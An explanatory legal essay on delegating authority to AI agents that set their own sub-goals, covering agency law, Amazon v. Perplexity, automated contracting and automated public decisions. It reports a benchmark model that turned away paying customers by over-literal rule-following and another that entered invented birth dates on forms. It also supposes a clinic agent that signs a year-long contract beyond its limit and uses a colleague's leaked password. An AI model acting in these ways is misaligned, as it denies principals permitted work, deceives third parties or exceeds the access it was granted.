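# Legal delegation of authority to autonomous systems that set their own sub-goals

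## What it means to delegate authority, and how a system comes to set sub-goals

Legal delegation of authority to an autonomous system means letting software make decisions that are meant to count as those of a person, a company or a public body. The software is usually an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that plans and acts with tools, such as a web browser or a payment card, to reach a goal. (The word "agent" here carries no legal status.) Users had to spell out each operation for older software, but they can give an AI agent just the goal. The agent then sets its own intermediate objectives, or sub-goals, and changes them as results come in.

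A clinic might tell an AI agent to keep it stocked with gloves and syringes for a quarter, for no more than $40,000, without naming a supplier, order size or delivery date. Someone or something still has to choose these, and the choices affect the clinic because its nurses need the supplies and it pays for them.

### Delegation, scope and discretion

To delegate is to give another the power to make decisions or take actions that count as one's own, while remaining answerable for them. The principal is the person or body whose authority is being used, here the clinic. In private law, the standard delegate is a legal agent, a person who has agreed to act for the principal. DeMott and Tan (2025), summarising US and English law, define the relationship by the legal agent's power to affect the principal's legal relations and the principal's continuing right of control. For example, if the clinic's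 purchasing manager orders gloves in the clinic's name, the clinic must pay for them.

The scope of authority is the set of actions the principal has permitted, expressly or by implication. Discretion is the room for choice inside that scope. A manager told to buy gloves "at a reasonable price" has a good deal of discretion over brands but no authority to buy a van. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) comes from a summary of US agency law that courts treat as a standard reference. Under its test, a legal agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. That belief must rest on what the principal has already communicated, by words or conduct.

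Giving an order differs from delegating authority because an order specifies the act. A clerk who sends a completed form for 50 boxes of gloves to a named supplier carries out a decision that the manager has already made. The clerk may still be a legal agent, but has no discretion. Using a machine is like giving an order in this respect. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe conventional software as a tool that executes the action the user specifies, as when a spreadsheet recomputes its cells. But with AI agents, they write, "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means."

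Whoever asks for advice still makes the decision. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for a digital-identity standards body, Bucci and Lu argue that software influences a decision when it recommends something, but exercises authority only once it commits resources or changes something in its surroundings.

That line can be hard to find in practice. The startup Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco, and in August 2026 a worker there lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a dismissal by Luna. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. In the second account, Luna advised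 on the dismissal itself, but it was managing the worker when it issued the warnings, and those warnings built the case that the humans reviewed. Bucci and Lu allow for such arrangements, in which software prepares or filters decisions and so shapes an outcome it does not formally decide.

### The rule against delegating further

Under the old maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate. In private law, the maxim applies to legal agents. The English court in *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), in a passage that the legal news site TheNigeriaLawyer quotes, read it as preventing an agent from making a third person the agent of his own principal. The rule exists because the principal chose the agent and trusted the agent's judgement.

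A principal who trusts the substitute can therefore agree to an exception to the rule. Under the American Law Institute's text, a legal agent may appoint a subagent if the agent has actual or apparent authority to do so. Apparent authority is authority that an outsider reasonably infers from the principal's conduct. The appointing agent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

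Public law is stricter because the official who holds a statutory power does not own it. Parliament created the power and chose who should exercise it, so permission to delegate it has to come from the statute. The people affected, such as taxpayers and visa applicants, did not choose the official either. The Australian Government Solicitor, which advises federal departments, explains the consequences in *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022). As a starting point, the holder of a statutory power must exercise it personally. If the holder abdicates it to someone else, the resulting exercise of power is invalid. Where an Australian federal statute lets an official delegate a power, the official normally cannot also pass on the power to delegate.

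Public delegation also differs from private agency in who controls the decision. A private principal controls the agent by definition, but under Australian federal law a public delegate must use their own discretion, and the official who delegated the power generally cannot direct them. The decision is legally the delegate's own act, although the law treats it as the delegator's for the purposes of the statute that contains the power to delegate.

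Courts have relaxed the maxim where government could not function otherwise. In *Carltona* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials may act in a minister's name. AGS explains that the court relied on the minister's responsibility to parliament and on the large number of functions ministers have. Australia's High Court reasoned similarly about a tax commissioner who could not personally deal with millions of assessments.

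Suppose a clinic's purchasing manager wants to hand the buying to software, and that software can be a delegate at all. If the clinic is private, its owners can agree to this, but lawyers for a public hospital that buys under a statutory power first have to check whether the statute allows it.

### How an AI agent works

At the centre of a typical AI agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A second program surrounds it and supplies the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. When the model's output is a request to use a tool, the surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. For the clinic, one turn of this loop might look as follows:

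1. Goal: keep the clinic stocked for the quarter, within $40,000.
2. Plan: count the stock, estimate weekly use, order from the usual supplier.
3. Action: query the stock system and the supplier's website.
4. Result: the gloves will last nine days, and the supplier has none for three weeks.
5. Revised plan: find another supplier, then order.

The agent then acts on the revised plan and repeats the cycle until the model's output marks the goal as reached or something stops the program.

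*ScopeAct* (2026) describes a system for operating mobile phone apps. A planning component turns the user's instruction and the first view of the screen into an ordered list of sub-goals and a set of notes to carry between steps. Each sub-goal contains a local objective with its own completion condition, such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed", and any text that the system must type. A second component chooses the actions and hands control back when it signals completion or an interruption.

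It matters for the law that the user wrote only *u*, while the software wrote every item in *G*, including the conditions under which each item counts as done.

Businesses already give AI agents broad goals and let them set their own sub-goals. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven office vending machines whose AI agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. The company later gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, about $21,000 and a café in Stockholm. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona was instructed to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the operational details. To carry out these instructions, it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread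 and pastry wholesalers.

It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed such orders to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When old orders dropped out of the window, the model no longer had any record of them. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings. For delegation, the missing records matter more than the financial losses, because an agent relies on its record of past actions when it revises a plan. If that record has gaps, the agent can adopt a sub-goal that it has already fulfilled.

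The record of what such a system may do can also be hard to find. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain that development teams bury decisions about what a system may do in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings, although these decisions are basic commitments about the system. A lawyer looking for the clinic's grant of authority might find one sentence in a chat window and a spending limit in a configuration file.

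### Means, intermediate objectives and decision rules

When an agent revises its plan, it might change only how it carries out a step. If a supplier's website is down, for instance, the agent might send the same order by email. Cheong and colleagues give the example of an agent that rebooks flights and hotels after a delay, which leaves the traveller's destination unchanged.

An agent may also change its intermediate objectives by adding, dropping or replacing an outcome it tries to bring about. This happened when Anthropic let one of its Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop for its staff. An employee suggested taking pre-orders for specialised items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do so. The shop's overall purpose did not change, but it now had a new line of business and new commitments to customers.

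Decision rules are the criteria a system uses to decide a case, as distinct from the steps it takes to gather facts or carry out the result. In the San Francisco shop, counting late arrivals was fact-gathering and sending warnings was execution. How much lateness warrants dismissal is a decision rule. Stan reports that Luna itself had written the staff policy and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal. Changing a decision rule affects every later case, including those nobody had in mind when the rule changed.

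The boundaries between a change of means, a new objective and a new decision rule depend partly on how specifically the plan is described. Switching suppliers is a change of means if the step is "buy gloves", but something more if the step is "buy gloves from our usual supplier". One workable test for a new objective is whether the agent, if it stopped right there, would leave behind something the fixed step would not have, such as an account or a promise. A change of means leaves nothing extra. For decision rules, the test is whether the next case would be decided differently on the same facts.

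A rule's effect can change with how a system interprets it, even if its wording stays the same. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and run them for profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, from December 2026. Three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card and the ability to start further agents. One rule required delivery within 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra applied it so literally that it turned away paying customers. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a human. It also twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do.

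The sample was small, with five businesses per model over three days, and the next versions may behave differently. Still, the three models acted as if they had different permissions, even though their written permissions were the same.

### Four sub-goals that the clinic never listed

Back at the clinic, the agent has found that its usual supplier cannot deliver. Over the following weeks it adopts four sub-goals.

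An agent whose step is to buy gloves and syringes changes the means when it looks for a cheaper supplier of the same products. If it switches to thinner gloves because they cost less, it also changes the decision rule for what counts as an acceptable glove.

The system opens a trade account with the new supplier, which is a new sub-goal. The account is in the clinic's name, comes with the supplier's terms and will still exist after the gloves arrive.

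The agent signs a one-year contract to get a discount. This too is a new intermediate objective, and it changes the agent's decision rule from finding the cheapest way to cover the quarter to finding the lowest unit price over a year. Suppose the clinic would otherwise spend its full $40,000 limit every quarter and the discount is 10 percent. The contract then costs $144,000 over the year, which is 3.6 times the quarterly limit, but a program that checks only this quarter's spending would not flag it because the quarterly cost is $36,000.

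Finally, the agent sets out to obtain a login for a purchasing portal with better prices. This is another new sub-goal, but achieving it would expand what the agent can do. A login is a credential, a digital token that lets its holder use an account or service. The agent could ask the manager for one or use a password that a colleague left in a shared file, and either would fulfil the sub-goal. Bucci and Lu insist here on the difference between capability, which is the technical means to act, and authority, which is permission to act.

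Sorting the four this way does not show which of them the clinic authorised. The clinic might welcome the discount or object to the commitment, and its one-sentence instruction is consistent with either reaction. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) includes discretionary authority among the problems that agency law helps to identify in these systems.

Checking each action as it happens does not remove the difficulty. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a small example from software operations. An agent diagnosing a failed release may select an unreviewed version of a program, and it may route live traffic to the selected version, but it must not do both without a review in between. A checker that sees one action at a time has to make the same decision about the routing whether or not the review took place. Similarly,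 an invoice to the clinic for $3,000 worth of gloves looks the same whether it is for a single purchase or the first instalment of a year's commitment.

Courts assess a delegate's actions by asking what the principal permitted in advance, but an AI agent decides some of what it will do during the work. How can a permission given on the first day of the quarter cover, or rule out, an aim the system adopted in the fifth week?

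## Whether the law treats an AI agent as an agent or as a tool

Courts have dealt for centuries with delegates who stretch their authority. If the clinic's purchasing manager had signed the one-year glove contract, a judge would ask what the clinic had told the manager and what the supplier could reasonably believe about the manager's powers. Both questions come from agency law and assume that the signer was a legal agent. If an AI agent is just a tool, like a fax machine, the judge may never ask them.

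Most legal authority so far supports treating an AI agent as a tool. But much of it dates from when software was simpler, and the leading appellate decision is only four months old.

### The elements of agency

Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement, an agency relationship requires two persons, consent from both, control by the principal, and a fiduciary duty to put the principal's interests first.

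Software does not meet the first element because it is not a person under the Restatement, which requires "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations". A company counts as a person because the law lets it own property and answer for debts, but an AI model can do neither. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the Restatement's commentary describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

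Whether an AI agent can consent is not clear-cut, because the law judges consent by outward signs, and an AI agent can reply "I'll take care of it" just as a manager would. But a manager who agrees takes on obligations that he or she could have declined. A program can't consent in this sense because it is not a person and so has no obligations to take on.

Software comes closest to meeting the element of control. The clinic can change the instruction, cut the budget or stop the program halfway through an order. But the developer also has control, through training and through standing instructions that the clinic may never see.

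The remaining duty is to act "loyally for the principal's benefit", in the Restatement's words. Developers try to build in a similar effect. Wu cites OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. It forbids the assistant to pursue additional goals "as ends in themselves", which leaves room for sub-goals that serve the user's own goal. But if the clinic's agent steers orders to a poor supplier, the clinic cannot sue the agent for disloyalty or make it hand back a commission.

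### DeMott's "instrumentality" and apparent authority

*When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), by Deborah DeMott, who was the sole reporter, or lead drafter, of the third Restatement, applies the Restatement's principles to AI agents. DeMott argues that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the legal agent of neither, however independently it operates. Mik sets out this argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) and largely endorses it, adding that legal capacity comes from a legislature's decision and does not emerge from computing power.

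Mik also reasons that a legal agent must have its own assets, because it is liable for losses it causes. This requirement is too strict, since a penniless clerk can be a legal agent, but it does help explain why suing a program, which has no assets, would be pointless.

DeMott would still keep some of agency law, especially apparent authority, which could supply "anchor points for liability" when a business holds out software to the public. Suppose the clinic's agent writes to a supplier from the clinic's email address and signs a contract that its instructions ruled out. Apparent authority would protect the supplier, who cannot see those instructions, because the clinic's own conduct made the agent look authorised.

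Mik disagrees. If the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway and apparent authority adds nothing. The doctrine also requires an outsider who sees two entities, a principal and someone acting for it, and Mik doubts that a shopper on Amazon's website would distinguish the company from its bot. The doctrine fits even worse where the software runs unseen in the background or where two AI agents deal with each other.

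Whether the point about perception holds depends on how a business presents its software. A customer typing into a website's chat box probably thinks they are dealing with the shop itself. But a bread wholesaler could easily have taken Mona, the agent that ran Andon Labs' café, for a manager. Mik's argument from redundancy is better because it holds in both situations.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, tested the view that an AI agent is a tool. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. Amazon did not want the Assistant in its store. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that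 got around it.

Perplexity had also declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's account of the case, *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of covert intrusion under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. Amazon sued in November 2025.

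Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The customers had given the Assistant access to their accounts, but Amazon had refused it access. The trial court had to decide whether the customers' permission was enough without Amazon's.

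Judge Maxine Chesney held on March 9, 2026 that users' consent was probably not enough to authorize Perplexity's AI agents to access Amazon's systems. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a company using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook objected. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

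On August 4 the same court threw the injunction out. Judge Milan Smith's opinion did not reach the issue of permission, because it first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. The answer depended on how the product works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lays out roughly as follows:

1. The user tells the Assistant to find an item.
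2. The browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, and the court thought Perplexity had not gained access through the Assistant either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central passage: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". In the court's view, the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

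The court was also wary of Amazon's reading because the CFAA is a criminal as well as a civil statute, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Under that reading, a customer who used the Assistant might have been guilty of helping Perplexity break in. The Californian claim failed too. California defines access more broadly, but its statute is still aimed at the person who accesses a system or causes the access.

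The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the existing evidence. Amazon petitioned for a rehearing by the full court on August 18 (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

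Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. An error in the technical record could matter a good deal because the ruling rests on that record. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a popup citing the store's conditions of use. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

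### What the ruling leaves open for more independent systems

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. They expressly left tort claims open, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. That power can be useful to a platform. Ropes & Gray cite the data-scraping company hiQ, which won against LinkedIn on the CFAA in the same appeals court but later accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, after a trial judge found it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

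The ruling may also shift the risk onto users. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what happens to Perplexity's customers if Perplexity is not liable. If the customers are the ones accessing the site, Amazon might try to sue them.

It is unclear how far the court's reasoning extends to an agent that sets its own sub-goals. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court noted the Assistant could not operate wholly independently. Ropes & Gray read the decision as leaving room for a different result with a more autonomous agent, as does Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The reservation that Wu quotes from the opinion is narrower. The judges did not decide whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity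 itself enters Amazon's servers. That reservation concerns the provider's control, and an agent can become more independent of its user without its provider controlling it more closely.

Suppose the agent pursues the clinic's fourth sub-goal, the login for the purchasing portal, by signing in with the colleague's password, and the manager has never heard of the portal. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the agent is a tool, so the one accessing the portal must be the manager or the clinic. But the CFAA also requires intent. Perplexity argued that any intent to enter password-protected pages belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted at the user's direction. This argument gets weaker with every step the user did not choose. Perhaps nobody intentionally accessed the portal, in which case its owner has no claim under the CFAA.

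Wu objects for a different reason, arguing that the location of the software is a poor test. The same task might be lawful when the software runs on the user's laptop and a federal offence when it runs in a data centre. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. Wu would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. The provider would inherit the user's permission unless the website could show that the provider had used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

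This deals well with a disloyal provider. It helps less when an agent departs from its task and serves nobody's ends, as the clinic's agent arguably does when it borrows a password. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) treats such "autonomous drift" as a category in tort law separate from pure tool use and from cases where a person and an AI system plan together.

### Contracts that software makes

Contract law adopted the tool view much earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent", but its official commentary classes the program as a tool and holds the user responsible, because "the tool has no independent volition of its own". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or what the terms were.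 A program and a human can also form one. The clinic's one-year contract can therefore exist even though nobody at the clinic has read it.

In their commentary, the drafters assumed that software would stay within its preset programming, but they acknowledged that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to adapt the definition.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) deals more directly with unexpected actions, though it takes effect only where a state enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected action still counts as the user's. The other party loses the right to rely on the action only if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew,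 or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

This second condition is the obstacle for the clinic, because the supplier received an ordinary acceptance of an advertised discount and had no reason to suspect that the clinic wanted only three months' worth of gloves. An order for four million boxes from a clinic with six nurses would have given the supplier reason to suspect a mistake.

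In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia treated a chatbot's statements as the airline's own because the chatbot was part of its website. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told customers, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

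The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, and its decision binds no other court. It ruled on negligent misrepresentation, so it had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The case is good evidence that a business cannot disclaim responsibility for its software, but it does not establish that every promise a chatbot makes becomes a contract.

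### Whose knowledge counts

Even when the user is clearly a party to the contract, a court may need to determine what the user knew. A buyer who realises that the seller has made a fundamental mistake about the terms, and accepts the offer anyway, may be unable to enforce the contract. If software made the purchase, the court would have to decide whose knowledge counts.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using a program. After a fault at Quoine cut off its market data, the platform began selling off some customers' positions at whatever price was available. B2C2's program was built to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The going rate was about 0.04, so B2C2 sold its ether for roughly 250 times what it was worth. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and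 B2C2 sued.

The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program up to the moment of the trade. It asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept an offer at that price, and had set out to exploit this. It found that he had not, and B2C2 won on the contract. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

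The majority's test made sense because B2C2's program was deterministic: the same inputs always produced the same output. The programmer had chosen the fallback price in advance, so his reasons were worth examining. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of that programmer. The developer trained a general model without considering glove purchases, and the clinic's manager typed one sentence, so neither chose the price the agent paid in the fifth week.

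Suppose a supplier's website mistakenly lists $60 boxes of gloves at $0.60. The clinic's agent generates the note "probably a pricing error, order before it is corrected" and buys 1,000 boxes. Under the *Quoine* test, the supplier would struggle to escape the sale because no human on the clinic's side knew about the mistake. Agency law, however, charges a principal with notice of facts that a legal agent knows and that are material to the agent's duties. If the AI counted as a legal agent, the supplier could probably escape the sale.

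DeMott warns those who want AI agents to count as legal agents that, under this rule, a business might be deemed to know everything its software has processed. Mik doubts that the rule suits software at all, because "knowledge" spread across a neural network is hard to extract. This objection is weaker when the agent's log contains the incriminating note. Lord Mance's approach looks more promising for AI agents than the majority's because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular trade.

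### Other ways to fit AI agents into the law

Some scholars want to borrow from agency law without declaring software a legal agent. Kolt uses agency law and the economics of principal-agent problems to identify what can go wrong when one party acts for another. For example, an AI agent may have information that its user lacks, or favour someone else's interests. Kolt also warns that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly on systems that act very fast and for reasons people cannot inspect.

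Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, likewise find that the technical idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one. For instance, both fields recognise the problem of under-specification, where instructions leave too much unsaid. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering already deals with several of agency law's concerns, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. For example, a supplier's server can reject any order above $40,000, whereas a manager who overspends faces consequences only afterwards.

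DeMott replies that this kind of selective borrowing from agency law carries "the risk of unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics" that give it meaning. A court would run that risk if it moved from saying "this resembles a problem of loyalty" to saying "the software owed a duty of loyalty". Kolt's use of agency law as a checklist for designers and regulators seems to avoid the risk.

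Another approach is to focus on the developer rather than the user. Lee describes developers as "shadow principals". With Comet, for example, Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant its navigation instructions. Any such product provides instructions, however, and the Ninth Circuit held that this alone did not make the access Perplexity's. Before giving the label legal effect, a court would probably want evidence that the developer had steered the agent towards the developer's own ends, which is close to Wu's exception.

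O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without making them persons. Developers would design agents to be loyal to their users only within the law and to refuse illegal instructions, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. An AI agent cannot pay damages or go to prison, but the duty would work mainly as a design standard, which a government could enforce by refusing to deploy systems that do not meet it.

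Granting AI systems full legal personality would go furthest towards treating them as agents. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the option in *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that made no recommendation. One argument for it is that an AI system could be a defendant when no human is clearly at fault. The objection is that developers could use the system's legal personality to avoid liability, particularly if the system had no money.

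In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is "neither necessary nor sufficient". The law has recognised nonhuman persons, such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but all of them have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, acts in practice but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is answerable for it. Giving it legal status would not make a human answerable. This is a strong reply to anyone who cites the company as a precedent, because a company without directors would be just as hard to hold to account.

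### What turns on the choice

If the purchasing manager had signed the one-year contract, the clinic could have argued that the manager exceeded their authority. That argument fails if the clinic had made the manager appear authorised to sign such contracts, or if it ratified the deal by continuing to accept the gloves after learning the terms. Otherwise, the supplier has no contract with the clinic and must claim against the manager, who implicitly promised that they had the authority to sign.

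If the law treats the software as a tool, the clinic may have no defence in saying that the software exceeded its authority. The clinic started the software and the software sent the acceptance, so the contract binds the clinic. The clinic can still plead mistake or rely on a clause like the Model Law's, but both depend largely on what the supplier knew. The supplier has no manager to pursue instead, which is a good reason to make the clinic bear the loss.

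In tort, treating the AI agent as a tool can favour the clinic. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them, though since *Joel v. Morison* (1834) it has not been liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own. Someone who uses a tool is normally liable only for carelessness, as Air Canada was. If the agent sends other clinics a false accusation about a supplier, the clinic could be liable without fault if the agent is treated as an employee, but the supplier would have to prove that the clinic was careless if the agent is treated as a tool. The supplier might also sue the developer, since Yao would leave cases of pure tool use to the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings.

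Even if the limits on the agent's authority give the clinic no defence against the supplier, they may still matter to a claim against the agent's vendor. If the vendor promised the clinic that the software would respect a quarterly limit, the clinic may be able to recover its loss from the vendor, but it will have to prove what the limit was.

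## When a public body may let a system decide

A private clinic that lets software buy its gloves risks its own money. But suppose a statute lets the director of a public hospital waive a patient's fees "in special circumstances", and the director tells an AI agent to clear 900 waiting applications by the end of the month. The director can't make this lawful just by accepting the risk, because the power to waive fees came from a legislature.

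Much of what public bodies do raises no such difficulty. Australia's Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), considers that an agency needs no legislation to automate general office functions, such as allocating a minister's letters to staff. The hospital may not need legislation to automate its glove orders either, if it buys under the same ordinary capacity to contract that a company has. It does need legislation to automate fee waivers, because they change what a patient legally owes.

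### Does the system need a statute?

The usual argument for requiring legislation goes like this:

1. A public power belongs to the person whom the statute names.
2. That person may pass it on only as the statute allows.
3. A computer system is not a person to whom anyone can pass it.
4. So a system may exercise the power only if a statute authorises it.

Hardly anyone disputes that a public power belongs to the person the law names, but this matters only where somebody has to make a decision. If a statute provides that every waiver lapses after a year, a program that marks waivers as lapsed isn't exercising the director's power, because the statute itself makes them lapse. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which explains recent changes to the country's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), makes exceptions for such provisions and for programs that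 only help a human decision-maker, for example by doing calculations or recommending an outcome.

The rule against delegating statutory powers has limits. Under the *Carltona* principle, officials may decide in a minister's name even when the statute mentions only the minister. US courts presume that the head of an agency may delegate powers to subordinates. A statute's silence therefore doesn't always rule out delegation, and someone defending the hospital's agent could ask why it should rule out delegation to software.

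The standard answer is that software is not a person, and provisions that allow delegation usually refer to an officer or a person. But using a tool does not require delegation, just as an official who multiplies with a calculator has not delegated the arithmetic. If an AI agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held of Perplexity's Assistant, the director could claim to have decided all 900 applications personally, using software.

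Whether this works depends on how much the director decided. A director who drew up a table of incomes and family sizes, and had a program apply it, can fairly claim to have decided the cases in advance. A director who typed one sentence has not formed a view on any application, or even on what "special circumstances" means. So the argument for a statute also needs the premise that a decision exists only if somebody with authority has made up their mind. An Australian court adopted a very similar premise in a dispute over a form letter.

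### The tax letter that nobody checked

The Federal Court of Australia decided *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* in 2018. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to remit, or waive, the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer with authority to decide it in a deputy commissioner's name.

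The two men spoke by phone in early December and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax itself "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "be all over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano then keyed some information into a template. A computer generated a letter, which another office sent without Celantano reading it. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on the last day.

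In August 2015 the tax office told Pintarich that the December letter had been "issued in error" and that he still owed $361,222.47. In May 2016 it remitted part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office no longer had the power to make this decision, because the letter had already remitted nearly all of the interest.

All three appeal judges read the letter as the taxpayer had, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had not reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not remit more than $75,000. The majority accepted that this result might seem unfair and might make official letters less dependable, but thought the situation was unlikely to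 come up often.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the act arose within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He argued that an official who dictates a letter, gets back a wrong version and signs it unchecked has still made a decision, just as a court order is still an order when its wording isn't what the judge meant. He did not think that every official-looking document counts. People could ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, for example, but Celantano had the authority to decide the application. Kerr wrote that the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

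The court ordered Pintarich to pay the tax office's costs. It also refused to let him argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office was estopped (barred from going back on a statement he had relied on). He had raised these points only on appeal, and the office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at trial. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that the High Court declined to hear the case in October 2018. A senior tax official later told senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

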